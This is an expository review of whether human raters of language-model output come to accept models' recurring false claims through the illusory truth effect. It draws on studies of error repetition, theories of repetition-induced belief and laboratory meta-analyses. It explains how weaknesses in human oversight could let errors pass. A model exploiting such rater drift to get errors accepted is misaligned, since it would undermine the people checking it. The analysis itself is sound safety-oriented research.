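# Repeated exposure to model claims and the drift of human raters' judgement

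## Raters, recurring model errors and the question of drift

A rater is a person who labels, scores, compares or checks the output of a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many raters are paid annotators who work through a queue of answers. Others are doctors or lawyers who test a model in their own field, or employees who approve its drafts before anyone uses them. Developers rely on raters' judgements to train and evaluate models and to catch their mistakes.

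Models repeat some false claims, in the same or different words, so a rater who stays on one project can read the same claim many times. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. If that holds for raters too, they might slowly come to accept these recurring errors. That would be a case of drift, a systematic change over time in how a rater judges items of the same quality.

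### What raters do

Comparing answers is the rating work that shapes models most directly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, or score a single answer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores. A rater who prefers an answer containing a false claim therefore pushes the model very slightly towards making that claim.

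Other raters mark claims as true or false. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which two annotators with graduate training checked 500 answers that a text-matching program had scored as wrong. They saw the question, the correct answer with its accepted variants, and the model's full reply, but not the model's name. They confirmed that 493 were factual errors. A rater without such an answer key must look the claim up or rely on memory, so a feeling of familiarity can more easily mislead them.

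Evaluating a finished model often means checking another program's grades. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the answers in their study. They then checked 300 of its grades against human judgement, which served as the standard, and found one disagreement. Other people approve output in use, as when a clinician signs a note that a model has drafted. There may be no later stage to catch errors they miss.

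Human verdicts are the standard in all this work mostly because nothing better is available at the same scale. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this practice assumes that raters share an understanding of what they are judging, that their views persist across time and context, and that the task records those views without distorting them. When these assumptions hold, most disagreement is random error, and pooling the ratings recovers the signal. They write more about preferences than facts, but the assumption that views persist over time applies to both, and drift would violate it.

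### How often models repeat an error

Tan and colleagues give the clearest definition of a repeated mistake. They take a model's main answer to a question, produced by always picking the most probable next word, and generate 15 more answers with some randomness. If the main answer is wrong and all 15 others have the same meaning as it, the mistake is a self-consistent error. If even one differs in meaning, it is an inconsistent error. The test is strict, since a false claim that appeared in 14 of the 15 extra answers would not count as self-consistent.

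They applied it to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So the larger models made fewer mistakes, but a greater share of those mistakes were self-consistent.

These models date from 2024 and are far behind the best current ones. Newer measurements use looser or different tests, so none of them directly updates the result. Huang and colleagues resampled errors to which a model had assigned a probability of at least 0.95, using open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including two from the later Qwen3 series. In 68.4% of cases, ten fresh samples reproduced the same false name or entity. Such near-certain errors are a minority, though. They made up 1,768 of the 13,761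 wrong answers from the chat version of Qwen3-8B.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question. On 28% of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every participant's run, though each question had only about two and a half runs on average. Some of the questions also had doubtful answer keys, and shuffling the order of the options changed many answers, so part of the apparent confidence came from a preference for certain option letters. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, includes more recent models and two sets of documents for each question. When a model made a mistake on the first set, a mistake on the second was 6.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times as likely for Gemini. Hard questions alone would produce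 some of that pattern, and the second wrong answer need not match the first.

Many model errors do not recur. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that changing the prompt format changed models' answers to more than half the questions on a medical test. In one case, two versions of Llama3-8B gave the same wrong answer to a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the order of the options changed, the base version moved between answers, while the version tuned to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Invented references seem to recur less. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test that uses long conversations, the share of incorrect references that models repeated in later turns ranged from 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.5% for GPT-5.2.

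A rater who moves between models may see the same errors again if the models share them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Other studies report far more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

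The two figures differ partly because they count different things. The 87% counts only models that had already failed, and it comes from multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers to choose from. The 9.6% comes from free-form answers and counts every question on which the smaller model was stuck, including those the larger model got right. The second count is closer to what a rater experiences when switching models, but it rests on one pair of old models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) urge some caution about switching. They read models' verdicts on fixed claims from the models' internal activity. With their main method, two models both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time if they were from the same family and 8.9% of the time if they were from different families.

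### An estimate of exposure

An exposure is one occasion on which a rater reads a given claim. Suppose a rater on a medical project reads 200 answers a day, and one answer in 100 contains the advice to give tetracycline in pregnancy. Over 20 working days the expected number of exposures is

200 × 20 × 1/100 = 40,

or about two a day. If the error turns up independently from one answer to the next, chance alone would put most raters somewhere between 28 and 52.

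All three inputs are assumptions, and the rate of one in 100 is the weakest. It might suit a project on a narrow topic, or a team that tests successive versions of a model on the same prompts. On a general stream of questions, a given error would be much rarer, and at one in 1,000 the month's total drops to four. Filtering also affects how many recurring errors raters see. Tan and colleagues found that software which flags an answer when repeated samples disagree did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors. If a company uses such software to discard bad answers before rating begins, recurring errors will make up a larger share of the errors that reach raters. If it uses the software to choose which answers a person reviews, the reviewer will see fewer recurring errors, and the rest will reach users unreviewed.

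### The illusory truth effect

The illusory truth effect is the increase in a claim's perceived truth caused by earlier exposure to it. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* discusses the everyday case of advertising. For example, someone who hears on the radio every morning that a certain drink prevents colds may find the claim more plausible after a month, even though they have learned nothing about the drink. The usual explanation involves processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to read and understand.

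*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts the first experiment on the effect, by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated trivia statements over several sessions, and they gave repeated statements higher truth ratings than statements that appeared once, whether or not the statements were true. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies and found a small average effect (g = 0.37, where g is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation). They found no sign that rewording a statement removes the effect, though few studies had tried it. Rewording matters here because a model rarely words an error the same way twice.

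Two features of rating work make it risky to apply this result directly to raters. Raters often judge a claim's accuracy the first time they see it, which may weaken the effect. They may also see the claim far more often than laboratory participants do. Hassan and Barber (2021) report in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that almost all earlier studies used three or fewer repetitions, and that their own went up to 27. The imagined medical rater would pass three repetitions on the second day and reach 27 in the third week.

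### Drift and random error

Raters make mistakes for many passing reasons, such as misreading a word, sleeping badly or clicking the wrong score. These errors have no consistent direction, so averaging across raters reduces them. If each rater's score equals the item's true quality plus an independent random error, the typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of raters, so four raters halve it and 100 cut it to a tenth.

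Raters' judgement may also shift further the longer they work on a project. If half of them grow more lenient and half more severe, averaging their ratings still helps. But raters who work on the same model read the same recurring errors, and repetition would push them all towards accepting those errors. Averaging doesn't remove the part of the shift they share, however many raters the company hires, so that part can end up in the labels.

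Human feedback data contain errors that lean in one direction. In two data sets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was systematic, and that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is direct evidence about raters, but it concerns judgements of harm and does not address repeated exposure.

### Acceptance and discernment

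A rater who starts marking more false claims as true may have become more willing to accept claims in general, or worse at discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, measure discernment as the average accuracy rating of true items minus that of false ones, and measure any lean towards belief or scepticism separately. Across 303 results, they found that people told true news from false rather well and leaned slightly towards scepticism.

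The invented numbers below show two possible outcomes for a rater who judges 100 true and 100 false claims at the start of a project and again later.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| Later, after a general rise in acceptance | 90 | 30 | 60 | 160 |
| Later, after a loss of discernment | 70 | 30 | 40 | 140 |

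The false acceptance rate, the share of false claims that the rater marks as true, triples in both outcomes. After a general rise in acceptance, the rater is still right as often as before, so a manager who tracks only the percentage of correct verdicts would miss the change. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements that *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes, separates the two outcomes in a similar way. Its measure of sensitivity, d′, starts at 1.81. It stays there after the general rise, which moves only the threshold for answering "true", but drops to 1.05 after the loss of discernment.

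The effect of repetition on raters probably depends on which claims recur. Ye and colleagues found effects of similar size for true and false statements. So if a model's correct claims recur as often as its errors, raters should become more likely to accept both. But if the correct answers vary while the same few errors recur, only the false claims gain from familiarity, and raters' discernment falls across their work as a whole.

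### How directly anyone has tested it

The question is whether raters who repeatedly see the same model error become more likely to accept it, and by how much. A direct test would randomly assign raters to see a particular error often or seldom, then compare their judgements of it. No known study has done this with people who rate language-model output.

The closest study is *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It showed 1,200 people social media posts from two disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about COVID-19. Some participants saw word-for-word copies of a message, some saw versions paraphrased by ChatGPT, and a control group saw other posts. Belief in the exact claim was 0.13 points higher on a six-point scale after the paraphrased posts than in the control group, a difference that chance could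 explain (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). This result counts somewhat against a strong effect, but most participants disbelieved the claims from the start, and Dash and colleagues note that repetition works best on claims whose truth people are unsure of. A model's recurring errors are often of that kind, such as a plausible but wrong date or drug. The participants were also reading social media posts rather than working as raters.

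*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) reports 336,000 ratings of repeated and new statements, all made by language models standing in for social media users. Repetition produced a boost specific to truth ratings in only one of the four models, and the result is not evidence about human raters. The case for drift in human raters has to rest on inference from laboratory volunteers, content moderators, clinicians, and people who work with AI output without being its raters.

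## Theories of why repetition makes a claim seem true

Psychologists have four main explanations of the illusory truth effect. They overlap, and more than one may be right. They matter for rating work because they lead to different predictions about whether the effect survives rewording, wears off during a break or spreads to related claims.

### Ease of processing

According to the fluency account, reading a claim once leaves traces in memory that make it easier to read again. The reader notices the ease but not its cause, and when they judge whether the claim is true, the ease feels like evidence that it is.

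If that is right, other sources of ease should make claims seem true too. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students statements of the form "City A is in Country B" in colours that stood out more or less clearly from a white background. The students judged the clearer statements true more often, without any repetition. But the effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13 (like g, d measures a difference in standard deviations), compared with 0.49 for repetition in an older meta-analysis. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that later studies of visual contrast have had mixed results. Repetition may have a larger effect because it makes the meaning easier to grasp as well as the words easier to read.

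Physical measurements support the idea that repeated statements take less effort to process. Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, put electrodes on the faces of 75 students who were judging new and repeated statements. The students judged repeated statements faster and with less tension in the muscle that furrows the brow, and both differences shrank after a week. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used response times to split the decision into parts. Repetition sped up encoding, made evidence for an answer build up faster and biased people towards answering "true". Other accounts also allow for repeated statements being easier to process, as a by-product, so these results don't settle which account is right.

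The ease of reading a statement also seems to influence people less when they know why it feels easy. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) explain in *The Trajectory of Truth* that readers may discount the feeling if they realise it comes from having just read the statement. A rater who thinks "the tetracycline answer again" may therefore be fairly safe from mistaking ease for truth, at least while they remember the earlier answer.

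### Familiarity without a source

In the familiarity account, the reader recognises a claim, cannot recall where it came from, and attributes it to a more reliable source than the real one. A doctor might half remember that a certain antibiotic is safe in pregnancy and assume they read it in a textbook, when it came from a chatbot's wrong answer the week before.

People tend to believe what they think they have seen before. At the end of one experiment, Silva and colleagues asked students which statements they recognised from its first phase. The students had judged as true 65% of the statements they thought they recognised, but only 46% of those they thought were new. However, a claim may instead feel familiar because it seems true.

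A claim can seem truer to people who have never seen it before if they are told that others have. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* (Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach, 2021) reports two experiments with 468 participants. The experimenters told some participants that other people had already seen certain statements. These participants had seen none of the statements themselves, but they judged the supposedly repeated ones truer. The difference was smaller than with real repetition, and some participants may have guessed what the experimenters expected. Still, it suggests that some people infer that a claim is true from its repetition. If so, telling raters that a model gives the same answer every time could itself make the answer more credible.

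Repetition can also make people think they already knew a claim. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) reports this effect in four experiments, in which 773 people said whether they had known trivia statements before taking part. *The illusory certainty* adds that repetition raises people's confidence in their judgements. A rater who feels sure of having already known a claim has little reason to look it up.

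### Links between ideas

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that people judge whether a statement is true by what its parts call up in memory and how well those things fit together. On their account, reading a statement links its ideas, so someone who reads it again has more links that agree. *The illusory certainty* gives the example "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey". The claim is false, because the Andean condor is larger, but it sounds right to a reader who knows that condors are large and that California has large birds of prey. The same claim about a sparrow hawk would not sound right, even to a reader who knows all the words.

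This theory can explain why exposure sometimes makes a statement seem less true. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people rated statements that contradicted ones they had read before as less true than new statements, even though they responded to the contradictions faster. If ease alone determined how true a statement seems, the contradictions should have seemed truer. The experiment had only 89 participants, and nobody had warned them that some of the first statements were false, so they may simply have trusted what they read.

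The meaning also has to stay the same across repetitions. Ye and colleagues cite Udry and Barber's argument that statements which reuse the same ideas inconsistently do not come to seem truer. So if a model's answers contradict each other about whether tetracycline is safe, they should shift a rater's judgement less than if they all repeated the same mistake.

### Belief by default

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people at first believe any idea they consider, and must then "unbelieve" it if it is false. Rejecting an idea takes extra effort, so a tired or hurried reader may not do it, and each time a false claim is repeated, the reader may again fail to reject it.

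Mikell and Powell tested whether mere exposure to a claim creates a belief by checking whether people also came to accept the claim's implications. They wrote 24 false statements, which they called premises, and paired each with a statement that the premise implied was true or false. One premise said that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which implies, wrongly, that it went ahead during the world wars. Another said that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which conflicts with the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Participants read some of the premises and later judged the paired statements.

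Their judgements moved in the direction that the premises implied, up in some cases and down in others, whereas familiarity and ease would only have pushed them up. On the scale of the statistical model, the shift was 0.17 in the first experiment, 0.38 in the second and 0.14 in the third, compared with 0.35 for a group who thought the premises were facts. The effect is probably real but small. The 95% intervals all exclude zero, but in the first and third experiments they begin at 0.02 and 0.01, and when Mikell and Powell reduced the third experiment's ratings to "true" or "false", the interval included zero.

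The first experiment comes closest to rating work, because participants judged the premises' truth when they first saw them. The main comparison showed no increase in belief in the premises, but judgements of their implications shifted. Participants had given some form of "true" in 72% of their early answers, so they may only have wanted to stay consistent. In the second experiment, participants instead rated how interesting the premises were, and the shift was larger.

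Mikell and Powell think Gilbert's account explains this best, but the referential theory also predicts it. In *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, Zhou and Ding (2025) found that people judged statements to be truer when they were inferred from several earlier ones, even if the inference was invalid. They therefore favour the referential theory, but someone who believed the earlier statements and reasoned badly would give the same answers, so the result doesn't rule out Gilbert's account. On either account, a rater's acceptance could spread beyond the original error. A rater who has seen many answers that call tetracycline safe in pregnancy might also become more lenient towards answers that say the same of doxycycline, a closely related drug.

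### Learning that ease goes with falsehood

If people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Silva and colleagues describe how Christian Unkelbach tested this in 2007. Participants judged whether simple statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", were true or false, and were told each time whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint, hard-to-read colours and the false ones in strong colours. Participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, and they more often accepted the faint ones as true. When the difficult statements differed in repetition instead of colour, participants accepted new statements more often than repeated ones.

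Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repetition automatically makes processing easier, but that people can change how they interpret this ease. This makes it hard to argue that ease leads directly to belief.

Silva and colleagues found that habit harder to break when they trained people with repetition itself. They gave 25 students 60 easy statements with feedback, and every false statement was a repeat while every true one was new. When these students later judged difficult statements, they still called 62% of the repeats true, against 54% of the new ones. In a second experiment, students learned that statements in strong colours were false. They applied that rule but still called 74% of repeated statements true, against 57% of new ones. The groups were small and the training was short, so months of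 feedback might do more.

Rating work could provide such training if most of the claims that recur on a project are errors. Raters may then come to treat familiarity as a warning, but only if they regularly learn which of their verdicts were wrong. Raters asked to spot fabrications might also react to repetition differently from those asked to confirm facts. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true.

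### When repetition is a good guide

Judging a claim by how easy it is to process is often reasonable. People usually can't observe whether a claim is true, so according to Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), they use ease as a substitute because it tends to accompany truth. Silva and colleagues explain why ease should accompany truth. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many false ones, so the true version should turn up more often than any particular false one.

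Bayes' rule gives the weight that a repetition deserves:

odds that a repeated claim is true = odds that any claim is true × (chance that a true claim recurs ÷ chance that a false claim recurs)

Suppose 80% of the claims a person meets are true, so the odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1. If true claims are twice as likely to recur as false ones, the odds for a repeated claim rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If a rater works with a model whose claims are also 80% true, but whose false claims are four times as likely to recur as its true ones, the odds for a repeated claim are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

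When a model repeats the same error each time, the true version of a claim loses its usual advantage. Forty matching answers from one model are also much weaker evidence than the same answer from forty people who reached it separately. Raters may not notice that repetition has become a less reliable cue to truth, since Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their judgements.

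### What the theories predict for raters

The table applies each theory to a rater who has already seen an error. The entries are inferences from the theories, not findings about raters.

| Account | The error comes back reworded | It comes back after a delay | It comes in polished prose | The rater once marked it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Smaller effect, because only the meaning is easier to process | The effect fades | The error seems truer if other answers read less smoothly | The effect remains unless the rater remembers the verdict |
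| Familiarity | Smaller effect if the claim feels less familiar | The effect grows if the rater forgets the source before the claim | Smooth reading may feel like familiarity | The effect returns once the rater forgets the verdict |
| Referential | Nearly the full effect if the meaning is the same | The effect fades as the links weaken | Little change, unless the answer adds links between ideas | Smaller effect if the rater also learned the right answer |
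| Belief by default | Full effect, which may extend to implications | The effect lasts until the rater rejects the claim | Little change | Little effect if the rater fully rejected the claim |

Testing the effect after a delay is the best way to distinguish the theories. Henderson and colleagues point out that the effect should grow over time if it occurs because people forget the source of a claim, and shrink if it depends on how easily people process the claim or how familiar it feels. In their experiment, the effect shrank over a month, which counts against forgetting the source as the main cause.

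Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues cite evidence that ease of processing affects truth judgements only when easy and difficult statements appear together. A well-written error may therefore seem more true than a clumsy answer in the same queue, but polish may make no difference if every answer reads smoothly.

It is harder to predict whether an earlier "false" verdict protects a rater. Henderson and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted even though participants had learned which statements were false. Ye and colleagues cite work in which labelling a claim "disputed" did little to reduce the effect, but labelling it "false" eliminated it. In these studies, someone else supplied the verdict. Raters who looked up the right answer themselves would probably remember it better, and according to the referential account, the correct fact would also compete with the error.

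*The truth revisited* found, across several data sets, that some people consistently judge repeated statements less true than new ones, although all these theories predict the opposite. If raters differ in the same way, some will become stricter about a recurring error while most become more lenient, and a project's average will understate how much many raters' judgements have changed.

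## Laboratory experiments on repetition and belief

How far raters' judgement might drift depends partly on the size of the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have measured in nearly two hundred studies. None of these studies tested raters, so applying their results to rating work is an inference.

### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, participants read a list of statements, wait between a few minutes and several weeks, and then rate the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. The effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

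To choose their statements, Henderson and colleagues asked 77 people in the UK to rate 240 pieces of trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and kept the 64 true and 64 false ones with average ratings closest to the middle. One true statement was that the glabella is the area between the eyebrows, and one false statement was that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years. A new group of participants then read 64 of the statements and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport, which required reading it but not judging whether it was true. Immediately afterwards, they rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones. The statements that were repeats for some participants were new for others, so the two sets were equally plausible overall.

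The repeated statements received an average rating of 4.80 and the new ones 4.12, a gap of 0.68 points, although participants had learned nothing about whether any of them were true. Over four rounds of testing, 85% of the 567 participants gave the repeated statements a higher average rating than the new ones. The study was a Registered Report, which the journal agreed to publish before anyone had collected the data, so it can't have been published just because its result was positive.

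### The size of the average effect

Ye and colleagues extracted 366 effects from their 182 studies, which had 31,184 participants in total. The average effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). With an effect of this size, one participant's average rating of repeated statements would be higher than another participant's average rating of new ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed people a statement more than once before the test, so this is the effect of a single earlier exposure.

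The figure includes a correction for small-study effects. Small studies in this field tended to report larger effects, and few had null or negative results, which suggests that some studies with such results were never published. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect. The correction estimates the effect that a study with almost no sampling error would find. Ye and colleagues warn that it is less accurate when results vary as much as they do here.

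In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) report that they abandoned a planned meta-analysis because many older papers left out figures needed to calculate an effect size. Ye and colleagues instead estimated the missing figures. They estimated a standard deviation for 136 of the 366 effects, and the correlation between people's ratings of old and new statements for 282. When they tried the most extreme plausible values, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. The missing figures therefore probably matter little to the average, unless the papers that left them out differ in some way from the rest.

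A bigger problem is that the effects vary too much for the average of 0.37 to be more than a weak guide to what would happen on any one rating project. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.5 and 1.25, and about a fifth are below zero. Some of this spread is deliberate, since some experiments told people which statements were false, and some may be an artefact of converting different scales to g. The study features that Ye and colleagues recorded account for about 37% of the variation between studies.

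The table gives their results for some of those features.

| Kind of experiment | g | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Repeated in the same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
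| Repeated in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Each person rates old and new items | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 361 |
| Each person rates only old or only new items | 0.17 | −0.28 to 0.61 | 5 |

Only the difference between standard statements and headlines is statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.038). Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers who used headlines often didn't pick ambiguous ones, and that people may read anything that looks like a social media post more warily. Recurring model errors could resemble either type. A slightly wrong drug dose is like trivia, because it is plausible and hard to judge from memory, while an absurd claim is easy to recognize as false.

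The effect of repetition on belief did not vary reliably with several conditions that may differ between rating work and laboratory experiments. It was about as large online as in the laboratory, and about as large for true-or-false answers as for ratings on a scale. Warning participants that some statements were false did not reliably reduce it, so raters' general knowledge that models make mistakes may not protect them much.

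### The number of exposures

A rater may read the same error dozens of times. Hassan and Barber ran two experiments that come closer to this situation than most. In the first session, participants rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which appeared repeatedly. A week later, they rated the truth of the same statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
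|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, first experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Average rating, second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In both experiments, the first exposure produced about half of the total rise. Increasing the number of exposures from nine to 27 added only 0.09 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

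Hassan and Barber conclude that perceived truth rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Fitting such a curve to the five averages from the second experiment gives

rating = 3.84 + 0.33 × ln(n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier exposures. The curve never levels off. Between 27 exposures and the 40 that the imagined medical rater would have in a month, it rises by another 0.13 points. But it fits rather badly, because it predicts a rise of 0.23 from the first exposure, when the real one was 0.62, and a rise of 0.34 between the ninth and the 27th, when the real one was 0.09. The effect may simply reach a ceiling after about nine exposures. Either way, a rater who has met an error a few times has probably undergone most of the change that repetition will cause.

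These experiments were small. About 150 people signed up for each, and 51 and 57 remained. Hassan and Barber used only true statements because they didn't want to leave anyone with false beliefs. The exposures took place within a session of about an hour, whereas raters' exposures are spread over days. Based on preliminary results from their laboratory, Hassan and Barber expect spacing to strengthen the effect.

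Repetition can also reduce trust. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which Koch and Zerback placed a claim about microcredit in a newspaper interview up to seven times. The more often the claim appeared, the more readers suspected an attempt to persuade them and the less they trusted the speaker, which offset some of the gain in belief. A rater who notices that a model gives the same answer every time might grow suspicious too.

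### How the effect fades

Henderson and colleagues retested participants after a day, a week and a month. Each test used a different set of repeated statements, so participants had seen each one only once before. The statistical model also gives the effect as a multiplier on the odds of rating a statement above any given point on the scale. The last column of the table applies that multiplier to an imagined rater who accepts 10% of new false claims (odds of 1 to 9).

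| Time since exposure | Gap between repeated and new (7-point scale) | Participants who rated repeated statements higher | Multiplier on the odds | False acceptance rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 75% | 2.8 | 24% |
| One day | 0.39 | 72% | 1.8 | 16% |
| One week | 0.27 | 71% | 1.4 | 14% |
| One month | 0.14 | 61% | 1.2 | 12% |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that repetition multiplies the odds by the same amount for claims a rater would usually reject and for trivia nobody knows. Henderson and colleagues did not test this assumption.

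Other evidence on delay is less consistent. Ye and colleagues found an average of 0.46 for immediate tests, 0.33 for tests later the same day, 0.36 for tests within a week and 0.25 for tests after that. Most of these figures come from different studies with different tasks, so they are hard to compare. Henderson and colleagues mention one earlier experiment that found no effect after ten minutes but a clear effect after a week, and another in which the effect shrank over the same period. Their own result deserves more weight than either because they tested a large group of people at all four intervals with the same procedure.

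The decline applies to claims that people had seen once, so it doesn't show that a month away from a project would clear a rater's judgement. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, statements that people had seen 27 times were still rated 1.23 points above new ones after a week, on a shorter scale, and nobody tested them later than that. The medical rater also sees the tetracycline error about twice a day, and so would rarely go more than a weekend without a reminder.

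### Whether knowledge protects

Expert raters often know the right answer, but that knowledge may not protect them from the effect of repetition. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal, seem truer even to participants who showed in a later quiz that they knew the correct fact. They called this "knowledge neglect". Psychologists had long assumed that people go by how easily they can process a claim only when they don't know whether it is true.

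They also compared two models of how people reach a verdict. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease of processing leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance that they accept a false statement is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G].

If ease comes first, and people search their memory only when a statement doesn't feel easy, the chance is

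F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

The two models have very different implications for experts. Suppose a rater knows the answer 90% of the time (K = 0.9), guesses evenly (G = 0.5), and sees the same error so often that F rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The rater's false acceptance rate rises from 5.5% to 6% if knowledge comes first, and from 14.5% to 24% if ease comes first.

In Fazio and colleagues' 2015 study, the model that puts ease first fitted the data better than its rival. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The rival model contained more unknowns than the data could settle. It also assumed that people are as good at refuting false statements as at confirming true ones, but refuting should be harder because a person has to recall the correct fact and then notice the conflict. Shechter and Klauer add that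 the 2015 study counted some false statements as "known" when only 60% of a separate group could answer the matching question. After they revised the models, both fitted seven earlier datasets about equally well.

They then ran two experiments to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible false ones and absurd false ones. Repetition increased "true" answers to all three kinds, but least for the absurd ones (d = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements). Only the model that puts knowledge first fitted these results well.

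The second experiment is more like rating with a reference source on the screen. Before each statement, 126 students in Germany read either an irrelevant fact or a helpful one. For example, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before judging the claim that a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine. The helpful facts made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but Shechter and Klauer found no sign that they reduced the effect of repetition. Across both kinds of fact, repetition clearly raised acceptance of true statements (d = 0.50), while the smaller rise for false ones could have been chance (d = 0.14). The model that puts knowledge first again fitted better, but this time neither model fitted well.

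Knowledge probably weakens the effect of repetition on belief without removing it. Part of the weakening may come from measuring belief with true-or-false answers. If repetition made every claim seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, a claim that people accept 50% of the time would rise to 64% acceptance, but one that they accept 5% of the time would rise only to 10%. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, allowed for this distortion in reanalysing two earlier studies and report that the effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements. For raters, though, the rise from 5% to 10% is the more worrying, because it doubles the number of obvious errors that they accept.

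Firm opinions don't seem to prevent the effect either. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), people who accepted climate science saw a mix of claims typical of climate scientists and claims typical of sceptics. Fifteen minutes later, they rated sceptical claims they had already seen as truer than new ones. On a six-point scale, repeated claims averaged 3.37 and new ones 2.88 in the first experiment, and 3.78 and 3.18 in the second. Among the 36 participants most alarmed about climate change, the averages were 3.50 and 2.97.

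This is weaker evidence about experts than it may look, because people can accept climate science without knowing the facts behind a particular claim, and half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true. A closer test would have specialists judge errors in their own field.

### Claims in different words

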